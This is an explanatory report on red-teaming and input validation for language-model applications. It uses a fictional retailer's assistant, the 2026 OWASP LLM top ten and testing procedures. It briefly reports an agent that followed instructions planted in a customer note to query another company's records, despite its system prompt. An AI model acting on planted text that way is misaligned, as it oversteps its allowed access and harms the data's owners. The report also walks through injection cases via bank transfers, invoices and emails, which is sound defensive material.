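# Adversarial testing and input validation for deployed language-model applications, and what audits find missing

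## What is a language-model application, and how can hostile text get into it?

A language-model application is a product that combines a language model with instructions, data, ordinary code and often tools. Examples include customer-service assistants, document search and the writing aids in office software. These products take in text from many people, some of whom may want the product to leak data or misuse its powers. Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, is the authorised attempt to make an application fail as an attacker would. It is hard to establish how often organisations do this before release, partly because people disagree about what such a test has to cover. The necessary coverage depends on the application's parts and on where strangers' text enters it.

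### One request, from question to refund

A fictional retailer sells household goods online and runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant reads orders, help pages and customer emails, and can issue refunds. A customer logs in, writes that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for a refund.

Ordinary website code handles the message first. It checks the customer's login and assembles the text that the model will receive. This text starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions: answer politely, discuss only the shop's products, refund damaged goods up to £50 and pass anything larger to staff. In the next step, retrieval, the code searches the help pages for passages close to the question, finds the returns policy, and fetches the customer's order and recent emails. The code puts all of this, along with the question, into the context window, which is all the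 text the model reads at once, whatever its source.

The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, adds it to the end and repeats. Some of the resulting text is an answer for the customer, and some has a fixed format that the application interprets as a call to a tool, a function such as "look up order" or "issue refund". The application's code, not the model, carries out a refund. It receives the call, may or may not check the amount and the order number, and contacts the payment system. The outcome is added to the context window as text, the model produces a reply, and the code displays it in the customer's browser.

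*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attacks and defences, distinguishes three kinds of deployed product. In a plain chatbot, the user controls everything the model receives. In an integrated application, code between the user and the model writes the query. In an agent, the model also chooses and carries out a series of tool calls. The retailer's assistant looks like a chatbot to the customer, but it is an agent, and the customer never typed most of the text its model reads.

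### Where outsiders' text enters

Text from people outside the retailer can reach the model through:

- the chat box, where the customer types;
- photographs and receipts that the customer uploads;
- the support mailbox, which accepts mail from anybody, customer or not;
- order fields that buyers fill in, such as delivery notes and gift messages;
- notes in the customer record, where staff paste what callers and correspondents told them;
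- product reviews, supplier descriptions and public questions, if the help pages include them;
- results that come back from outside services, such as a courier's tracking message;
- summaries of earlier conversations, if the application stores them and loads them again;
- descriptions of tools that other companies supply, which the model reads in order to choose among them.

Someone watching the chat window would recognize only the first two as input. The others reach the model because the retailer's own code fetches them.

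A bank transfer can carry hostile text much as the delivery note does. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent the target €0.02 and put hostile text in the transfer's description field. When the account holder later asked the assistant an ordinary question about recent transactions, the application fetched the description along with the other transaction data, and the assistant displayed a fake request to reauthenticate inside the bank's own app. Blue41, a company that sells protection for AI agents, ran the test as a controlled demonstration. Blue41 and Bunq later confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability.

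Notes in customer records carry the same risk. Reco, another security vendor, reports a case in which such a note instructed an agent running on Anthropic's Fable model to query an unrelated company's sales records. The agent did so, even though its system prompt told it to treat record fields as passive data. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a system prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow its rules. LMU course notes for student programmers say that system prompts, like checks that run in a visitor's own browser, are useful but are not a security boundary.

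Attackers already use email this way. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported that the email-security firm Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. Such text is rare on the open web. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found a little over 12,000 instances, or about one in 100,000. Recorded incidents are also still few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (August 2026). That month, the security non-profit OWASP again ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks for language-model applications.

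### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection, a term the programmer Simon Willison coined in 2022, is input that makes the model act against the developer's intentions. It is direct when the user types it, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or email. At first, researchers assumed that the attacker would be the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the application could plant text where the application was likely to retrieve it. The paper demonstrated this indirect form against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat.

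Damianakis and Psounis formalize this by writing the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the collection of fetched material. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as information. An attacker inserts a text x into u (direct) or into one segment of d (indirect), hoping for a response R that meets some objective O against the application's rules or the user's wishes. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same x can fail on one run and succeed on the next. The attacker therefore looks for the x that maximizes the probability Pr[R meets O]. Even if x is only 50 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>250</sup> candidates, too many for any tester to try them all.

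A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. It targets the model's safety training, whereas injection targets the instructions of a particular application or user. Some attacks are both, but either can occur without the other. If a customer talks a retailer's assistant into recommending a competitor, that is an injection, and safety training doesn't prevent it because recommending a shop is harmless in itself. If a user gets a model with no system prompt to fulfill a forbidden request, that is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no application instructions to override. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) concludes that an agent that resists every jailbreak may still be open to direct injection.

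| Attack | Who attacks | Who is usually harmed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The retailer, or customers whose data leaks | A refund outside the rules, the system prompt, other people's records |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who can write to something the application reads | Often the user, sometimes the retailer | Private data, a false message in the retailer's name, an action with the user's permissions |
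| Jailbreak | Typically the user | People whom the content endangers, and the retailer's reputation | Content the model would otherwise refuse to produce |

Defence depends partly on who the attacker is. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that in direct injection and jailbreaks, the application has correctly authenticated the person giving the commands. The fault lies in what that person asks for. In indirect injection, whoever wrote the text never had authority to instruct the assistant. The retailer can suspend a customer who keeps attacking the chat box, but someone who emails the support address may have no account to suspend. The victim differs too. In many cases indirect injection harms the application's main user, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

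Some attacks are hard to classify as direct or indirect. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a retail client whose application checked photographed invoices and issued refunds automatically, sending doubtful cases to staff. Kroll's testers placed text on the invoice image, and the application approved the refund immediately, without manual review. The attack is indirect if classified by channel, because the hostile text arrived in a document. But the user uploads the invoice and the retailer bears the loss, as in a direct attack. NIST classifies attacks by attacker and would probably call this one direct, but a tester has to cover the invoice channel under either classification.

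Other sources also use the terms loosely. According to the security company Pillar Security, both OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and some vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. Willison (2024) objected to this blurring in the post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines prompt injection as requiring the application to join trusted text from the developer with untrusted text from someone else. The distinction matters because a test report that records "prompt injection: passed" may cover a few hundred attempts to elicit forbidden content but no hostile emails.

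### Why the SQL injection cure does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Suppose the retailer's website has a form for finding an order, and a careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change every order in the shop. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

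In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and that sentence enters the same stream of text as the recruiter's own instruction.

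*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) traces the problem to the model's first step, which converts each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model receives the developer's trusted text and the untrusted text joined end to end, and the same function converts both. Afterward, no tag marks which numbers came from which source. Developers do label the parts of a conversation by role, and the labels have some effect. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined models' internal representations and found that when a passage's label conflicts with its writing style, the style has more influence. Model companies also train their models to rank the developer above the user and the user above fetched documents, which makes the models more likely to follow that ranking but doesn't guarantee it.

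NIST likens the mixing of data and instructions to the flaw behind SQL injection, and the comparison correctly identifies the problem. David C objects to the conclusion that web developers tend to draw from it, that a proper fix must exist. David C instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that it will sometimes fail and ask what happens then. When the model can call tools, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The retailer should therefore assume that anyone who sends an email might one day operate the refund function.

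The practical risk depends on how often attacks succeed, and that rate has fallen. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, let through none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. These large gains are evidence against the idea that attackers can inject instructions at will. But they don't provide the guarantee of a parameterised query, which rules out SQL injection by design, and an attacker emailing a support mailbox can make more than 15 attempts.

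### Why testing the model does not test the application

The retailer can't rely on figures like these in place of its own tests, because the same model can give very different results in different surroundings. VentureBeat compared results Anthropic published in February 2026 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. In a system where the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

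The system prompt alone can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat product, than through the programming interface, because claude.ai's system prompt contains safety instructions. A month earlier, Anthropic had addressed some child-safety weaknesses in its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models largely by updating that prompt. A retailer that builds on the programming interface writes its own system prompt, so it does not get that update.

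Other differences lie outside the model. One of Kroll's clients ran a telephone assistant that verified callers by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. Kroll noted that a successful injection could disclose the transactions, and with them the answers to the security questions, and open the way to taking over the account. Testing the underlying model alone could not have revealed this risk, because it arose only when the client's developers gave the assistant both the transaction data and the ability to reset passwords. Kroll sells such tests and so has an interest in finding work for them, but the argument does not depend on trusting Kroll. NIST similarly notes that different organisations often train the model and build the application, and that the application's own context can create new routes of attack and expose new data. Moia and colleagues conclude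 that developers must test the integrated system before release even when they use an off-the-shelf model.

The untested part makes up most of the retailer's product. The retailer's developers decide whether the order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders or any order whose number it is given, and whether the £50 refund limit is enforced in code or only stated in the system prompt. They also decide whether the assistant reads unsolicited email while it has access to the refund tool, and whether the browser treats the model's reply as plain text or as a web page with working links. If the order lookup accepts any number, even the most robust model will pass along a customer's request for a stranger's order, and the customer can obtain the stranger's address.

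## What are the OWASP top ten risks, and how were they ranked?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its top ten list of web application risks has influenced training, security programmes and purchasing for more than two decades, according to an OWASP conference programme (2026). In 2023 OWASP started a companion list for language-model applications, which gives developers, testers and auditors common names for what can go wrong.

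### Three editions

Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list and still helps lead it, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out. That edition had separate entries for insecure plugins, overreliance on a model's answers and model theft, according to the notes in *owasp top 10 llm*. The 2025 edition, which OWASP released in November 2024, used none of those three names. Its additions included system prompt leakage and weaknesses in the databases used for retrieval, according to the reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026).

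The third edition appeared in August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes it as a guide for developers, software architects and security teams, with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations. It kept all ten categories from 2025, renamed one and reordered eight.

The reordering can confuse readers of test reports because OWASP numbers the entries by rank. "LLM06" meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. OWASP's own website was inconsistent for a while. On 5 August, the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, while another page offered the 2026 edition, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading of the new document in Chinese. A supplier that says it tested for LLM06 should therefore say which edition it used.

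### The ten risks in the 2026 edition

1. Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, as described earlier. A hostile email to the support mailbox could lead the retailer's assistant to issue a refund that nobody should receive. The 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that end up in the application's stored memory and affect later conversations.

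2. Sensitive information disclosure occurs when an application reveals confidential data to someone who has no right to it. A customer asks about a delivery and receives a stranger's address.

3. Excessive agency means that the model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act alone than its job requires. An assistant that needs only to read orders, but can also delete them, may delete one after misreading a message. This can happen without any attacker.

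4. Supply chain risks come with the models, datasets, software packages and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) that a developer gets from other people. If an attacker replaces a downloadable model with a tampered copy, the retailer may install the copy without noticing.

5. Data and model poisoning is the manipulation of the data that a model learns from, or of the documents that an application indexes for retrieval. A poisoned model can behave normally in every test and then recommend a fraudulent supplier when a particular phrase appears.

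6. Unbounded consumption means that the application doesn't limit how much computation its users can trigger. An attacker can run up a bill that the retailer can't afford, which security people call "denial of wallet", or make the assistant unavailable to everyone else. With enough queries an attacker may also be able to build a copy of the model.

7. Misinformation is false, incomplete or unsupported output that looks credible enough for a person or a program to act on. The assistant invents a 60-day returns period, and the customer misses the real deadline.

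8. Hidden context exposure is the disclosure of material that the model reads but the user isn't supposed to see, such as the system prompt, descriptions of tools and retrieved policy documents. Someone who learns that the assistant can refund up to £50 without involving staff knows to ask for £49.

9. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect search systems that find documents by meaning. These systems compute an embedding (also called a vector) for each document and look for those closest to the embedding of the question. When several companies share such a system, one may be able to infer what another's documents contain even though the login checks work, according to SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with OWASP.

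10. Improper output handling means that the application passes the model's output to a browser, database or other program without checking it first. The customer's browser might run code contained in a reply, or automatically load an image whose web address carries the customer's data to an attacker.

The eighth entry, the one OWASP renamed, was called system prompt leakage in 2025. The practitioner's review *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* called that name confusing and argued that the real danger is developers believing system prompts are secure and putting secrets in them, when the prompts are "basically public". In the 2026 text, OWASP partly addresses this objection by telling developers to assume that users can discover any hidden context, to keep passwords out of it, and never to rely on it alone to decide who may do what. The severity of a leak depends on what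 the developer put in that context, since a password could open a database while an instruction to be polite is harmless.

One attack can involve several of the ten risks. Eric describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges them in rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final harms at the centre. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling are mainly amplifiers. If a hostile email makes the retailer's assistant send out a customer's records, the injection is the entry point, the assistant's unnecessary permission to send email is the amplifier, and the disclosure is the harm. An analyst could reasonably file that incident under any of the three, and the choice affects the incident counts that OWASP used in its ranking.

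### What testing, input validation and monitoring can do about each risk

Eric also sorted the entries by where their main defences belong. For six of them, including prompt injection and excessive agency, the defences act on a single request as it passes through the application. Supply chain and poisoning problems enter when somebody obtains, trains or updates a component, so checks on a customer's message come too late. Unbounded consumption calls for spending limits, and misinformation for checks on whether answers are true. The table applies the same reasoning to the retailer's assistant, with "Little" marking the entries where input validation offers little protection.

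| 2026 entry | What an adversarial test could reveal | What input validation can do | What monitoring can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Which channels let a stranger steer the assistant, and how often | Block some hostile text and restrict sources, but not catch every wording | Flag tool calls that don't fit the customer's request |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Whether one customer can obtain another's records | A lot, if code checks permission before fetching a record | Spot unusual lookups and personal data in replies |
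| 3. Excessive agency | What a misled assistant is able to do | Check the amount, order and permission before a tool runs | Record tool calls and raise an alarm at odd refunds |
| 4. Supply chain | Strange behaviour in a supplied model, if a test happens to trigger it | Little: the bad component is already inside | Notice changed behaviour after an update |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Some planted falsehoods, though a secret trigger may escape | Little once a model has learned from bad data; screening documents before indexing helps | Trace suspicious answers to the documents behind them |
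| 6. Unbounded consumption | Requests that cost far more than they should | Cap the size and number of requests | Track cost per user and stop runaway sessions |
| 7. Misinformation | Wrong answers to questions whose answers the tester knows | Little: an honest question can get a false answer | Compare a sample of answers with their sources |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Which instructions and tool descriptions a user can extract | Little: a filter catches blunt requests but misses indirect ones | Search replies for passages of the system prompt |
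| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Whether searches cross the boundary between customers | Check permissions before retrieval and screen new documents | Log which documents each answer used |
| 10. Improper output handling | Whether a browser or database runs what the model wrote | Little: the remedy is to check the output | Detect unexpected code and links in replies |

Five of the ten entries carry the mark, and a retailer that only buys an input filter has left most of the work on those five undone. The filter also does less for excessive agency than readers might infer from the table, because the useful checks for that risk are ordinary code that examines a proposed refund, not the wording of the customer's message.

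Monitoring helps somewhat with every entry, but only if the application records enough. For agents, OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends logging which agent acted, what it did, what the target was, and whether the rules allowed the action. The logs should be stored where the agent can't alter them. Even then, most of the measures in the monitoring column detect harm after it has begun.

### How OWASP combined a vote with incident records

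OWASP based the first two editions on expert judgement alone. For 2026 it again held a vote among practitioners, but it also compared the result with records of past problems. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers, programs that assigned each record to a category. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the classifiers to sort.

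The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. OWASP's leaders explained that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't overrule practitioners' collective judgement. They considered a one-quarter weight enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely.

These weights don't fully explain the final order. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have ranked eleventh at best on incident counts alone. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that risk came second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have used another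 method. It may have averaged scores instead of ranks, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote, or applied some further judgement. Either way, practitioners' opinion, rather than the incident data, largely decided first place.

A record in a vulnerability database typically describes a flaw in a product, while a record in a database of harms describes an event. Thousands of companies may use the flawed product, and no attacker may ever have exploited the flaw. Adding the two kinds of record together gives a count of published reports, which does not show how likely a particular application is to suffer an attack this year.

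### Why so few recorded incidents of prompt injection?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the document's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". By this account, the public record understates the danger because mature security teams spend substantial sums defending against it.

Effective defences may explain the low count, and they wouldn't justify ranking the risk low. But the count alone can't show that defences are the cause. Invicti, which sells security testing, overreaches when it says low counts mean "the defenses are working", since the count would also be low if hardly anyone attacked. Organisations also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet these rank second in both the vote and the incident record, if Invicti is right that the two "fully agree". The explanation also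 conflicts with the common claim that organisations often skip adversarial testing. If many applications went into service untested and poorly defended, they should be producing the incidents that mature teams prevent.

Under-reporting could also explain the low count. A company whose assistant leaks data has little reason to announce it, and a flaw in one retailer's private application may never qualify for a public vulnerability database. Outsiders know about the test on Bunq's assistant because the security vendor that ran it published an account. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will solve only part of this problem. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, points out that the act covers products and not the way an organisation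 deploys an agent.

Under-reporting could explain the ranking, though, only if injections go unreported more often than other failures. They might, because they can be harder to notice. When a hostile email triggers a refund, the payment log shows an ordinary refund, and the retailer may never connect it to the email. But a customer who receives a false answer or a stranger's address can see that something is wrong.

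Misclassification may also help explain prompt injection's low place in the incident ranking. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a route to other harms, including the disclosure of sensitive data. Incident reports tend to describe the harm, since that is what the victim noticed. A classifier that reads "assistant disclosed customer records" will probably choose sensitive information disclosure, whether or not a hostile document caused it. At least ten other categories ranked as high as prompt injection or higher, so if each record went into a single category, prompt injection had at most 603 of the 6,639 sorted records. A larger number, 1,075, lacked enough detail to sort. If many of those involved prompt injection, its rank could change a good deal, although nothing published by OWASP suggests that they did.

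Practitioners may also overestimate the risk. The scan described earlier found hostile instructions at only about one web address in 100,000. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* reports that the security firm Forcepoint catalogued ten real-world examples in April 2026. That is a small number for the attack ranked first, though a catalogue of examples doesn't measure how often attackers use them. The voters know these attacks from their work, and many also have a commercial interest in them. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the falling attack success rates Anthropic has reported for its recent models.

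Still, practitioners can have good reasons to rank a rare event first. Wiz describes a demonstrated attack in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant leaked secrets without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. One such flaw in a widely used product could expose many organisations but would count as a single incident. Practitioners may have voted based on how bad they expect a successful attack to be, which the incident data don't measure because they only count published reports.

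Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If the defence effect is the explanation, logs from well-defended applications should contain many blocked attempts, and similar applications with weaker defences should suffer more successful attacks. If practitioners overestimate the risk, attempts should be rare in both groups, and weakly defended applications should suffer little harm. Public incident lists don't contain enough information to settle this. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which has more than 7,000 entries, gives the date, title, severity and category of each incident, but not the number of failed attempts or applications at risk.

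To measure under-reporting, researchers could compare the public record with confidential sources such as insurance claims and the files of firms that investigate breaches. Misclassification would be the easiest to check. Several people could reread a random sample of the 7,714 records and label the cause and the harm separately, and OWASP could then recount.

In Stack Overflow's *making the owasp top ten in the vibe code era* (2026), one of the makers of OWASP's web list explains that small penetration-testing firms share anonymised reports with the team, and vendors of scanning tools share their results. The team counts types of weakness instead of individual flaws in named products. Similar reports might help rank the risks to language-model applications. If they included the tests that found nothing, they would show what share of tested applications an injection can defeat, though not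 how often criminals attempt one.

I think misclassification probably explains part of the gap, because injection is a cause and most of the categories ranked above it describe effects.

### The opposite gap for misinformation

Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top by incident count. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list. The combined ranking moved misinformation from ninth place to seventh.

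OWASP's reason is that wrong answers now have worse consequences. The 2025 entry mostly concerned people who trusted fluent text too readily. Applications now also use a model's output to write code, approve actions and call tools, so, in OWASP's words, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". In a hypothetical example from Invicti, a developer's assistant reports a critical security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

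The count for misinformation deserves as much suspicion as the count for injection. Any user can come across a false answer without attacking anything, so a database of AI harms is likely to collect a lot of them. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, suggests that the vote measures what practitioners worry about while the data measure what has caused harm. Security practitioners mostly worry about attackers, and misinformation doesn't require one, so a low vote may partly mean that the voters regard false answers as somebody else's job. If the retailer's security test covers only hostile users, it may never check whether the assistant states the returns policy correctly.

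### Which risks moved most

In the 2026 edition, unbounded consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth. Excessive agency rose three places, from sixth to third, and misinformation rose two. Improper output handling fell five places, from fifth to tenth, and the other four entries that moved (supply chain, data and model poisoning, hidden context exposure, and vector and embedding weaknesses) each fell by one. Some commentary gets these changes wrong, including Invicti's, which calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list.

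OWASP links the rise of unbounded consumption to attackers' ability to trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, as the model reasons at length, calls outside services and retries failed steps. A limit on messages per minute does little to prevent this.

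Excessive agency started in eighth place in 2023 and has risen in both revisions since. The Japanese-language column *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (NTTデータ先端技術, 2026) compared the texts and found that OWASP had added little to this entry. It concludes that a foreseen problem has now appeared in practice as more companies deploy agents. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking, and argued to ReversingLabs that restricting agents also restricts their ability to find and repair their own security flaws.

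Since the list always has ten places, an entry can fall because others rose past it, even if the risk hasn't shrunk. The entry on improper output handling, for example, now covers more than it did in 2025, including programs that automatically load links from a model's reply.

### What the list is for

The list is meant to raise awareness of common risks. OWASP's conference programme recommends using the older web list in the same way, and "not as a compliance checklist". The language-model list doesn't specify how many attacks a tester should attempt, through which channels, or what success rate is acceptable, and OWASP doesn't certify applications against it. OWASP publishes its testing guides separately.

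A supplier's statement that it "tested against the OWASP top ten" therefore conveys very little. The supplier could have made thousands of attempts through every channel in the retailer's assistant, or typed ten messages into the chat box, one for each entry. The rank order is also a poor guide to priorities. Excessive agency poses little risk in a document-search tool that can't take actions, but it may be the most expensive risk for an assistant that issues refunds.

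The list also doesn't cover everything an agent can do, and OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Respan's *owasp llm top 10* explains that the language-model list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two, and OWASP advises developers to read both. The retailer's assistant answers questions from help pages and also issues refunds, so its testers need both lists to decide what to test.

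## What does adversarial testing of an application involve?

OWASP explains how to test in documents separate from its top ten lists. OWASP (2025) published a first guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025. In November 2025, OWASP (2025) released the AI Testing Guide, a catalogue of repeatable tests. The guide's file listing includes 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Direct and indirect prompt injection have separate tests, so a supplier can't cover both by typing into a chat box. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, describes the whole procedure in eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

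### Authorisation and scope

Before anyone attacks the retailer's assistant, someone with authority over it gives written permission that specifies which systems the testers may attack, from which accounts and on which dates, and whom to call if something breaks. In the manual's first phase, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust, teams also define their objectives and assemble people with the right mix of skills. The retailer owns the assistant's code, but it rents the model, and other companies run the payment and courier services. The retailer can't authorize attacks on other companies' systems, so the testers need those companies' consent or harmless stand-ins for the systems.

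Most of the test should run on a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a dummy payment system, because testers who extracted real addresses would themselves be leaking the retailer's customer data. The copy has to match the real product, though. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a web page that its maintainers keep updating, advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. It also advises sending attacks to the application, not directly to the model, so that they go through the same filters as customers' messages.

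### A map of inputs and permissions

The testers next list every place where outside text enters, who can write there, and what the assistant can do after reading it. A retailer's own testers can get most of this from the developers. Testers acting as outsiders have to infer it from the assistant's behaviour, which is the purpose of the manual's reconnaissance phase.

The map becomes useful when each input has a failure condition beside it. Microsoft's red team works in this direction. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend starting from the harm that could occur and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because a tester who starts from a favourite technique may find only curiosities. For the retailer, part of the map might look like this:

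| Input | Who can write to it | What the assistant can do next | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Any logged-in customer | Look up orders | A reply contains another customer's order details |
| Uploaded photographs | Any logged-in customer | Refund damaged goods | A refund above £50 goes through without staff |
| Support mailbox | Anybody | Look up orders and issue refunds | The payment system receives a refund that the account holder never requested |
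| Product reviews | Anybody who has bought something | Answer questions about products | A reply links to a website that the retailer doesn't control |
| Courier's tracking messages | The courier, or someone who has broken into its systems | Tell customers about deliveries | A reply asks for a password or card number |
| Summaries of past conversations | The assistant, repeating what it read earlier | Anything above, in a later conversation | Hostile text from one conversation changes the next |

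Testers should write these conditions down before the first attempt, because awkward results are easy to explain away afterwards. They also have to agree on how much harm is acceptable. The retailer may tolerate a rude poem but not a leaked address. OWASP advises judging severity together with likelihood, and assuming that attackers already know every published attack. It also allows testers to count an attack as acceptable if it sets off an alert and somebody would respond in time. That may be a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release the product, but testers should still record the attack as a success, because an alert may go unread, for example on a Sunday.

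### Manual and automated attempts

The simplest tests call the application's functions directly, without the model. Testers send the refund function a request for £500. If the function pays, the £50 limit exists only in the system prompt, where injection can bypass it. Then they log in as one invented customer and use the order lookup to request another customer's order. By OWASP's standard, the lookup fails if it returns the order, even if the model doesn't go on to reveal it. Ordinary code usually gives the same result for the same input, so a few attempts can be enough for these tests.

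The testers also need to see how the assistant behaves when nobody is attacking it. If it already grants an honest request for a £60 refund without staff approval, getting the same refund during an attack doesn't show that the injection worked.

Testers then attack the whole application by hand. They can follow up a hint, such as a reply that mentions an internal rule, and combine inputs in ways that a script's author didn't foresee. In one Microsoft operation, testers found that a model that accepts both images and text usually refused harmful requests when they were typed, but often complied when the same instructions appeared in an image. Testing only typed requests would have missed this weakness.

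Software extends this work by varying the wording, format or language of a base set of attacks, sending the variants to the application and recording what happens. OWASP advises testing single messages and long conversations separately, because an assistant that resists the first message may comply by the tenth. Testers also repeat each attempt, because the model's replies vary from run to run.

Testers should deliver indirect attacks through the channels the application actually uses. A hostile email, for example, should arrive through the test mailbox, and the testers should confirm that the application fetched it before they check whether the model followed its instructions. Otherwise they may record a resisted attack when the model never received the text. They should also plant hostile passages in documents that rank low in a search, because retrieval sometimes returns unexpected ones.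 For the persistence phase, they can delete a planted document and check whether its text remains in the search index or in a stored summary.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large automated test of two public-facing chatbots before their release at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The team applied attack templates to 1,600 basic prompts to produce another 33,600, an average of 21 variants per prompt. The software treated each chatbot as a black box, sending prompts and reading replies through one interface, so the results reflected the system prompt, retrieval and filters together. The test checked the replies for undesirable content, unqualified specialist advice and political content.

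The evaluations exposed problems early enough for the developers to address them before launch, but they tested only whether a reasonably knowledgeable user could break the chatbots with simple or common attacks. The method scores individual text replies, which suits a product that only answers questions. The retailer would also have to test long conversations, hostile emails and tool calls, and even a much larger set of chat prompts wouldn't replace those tests.

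### Scoring the attempts

Ordinary code can check whether an attempt caused one of the retailer's most serious failures. The dummy payment system's log records every refund. If each invented customer has a unique address, a text search can find any reply that contains another customer's address. OWASP recommends pairing each attack with its own detection method, and says checks on downstream effects usually work better than scanning the model's output.

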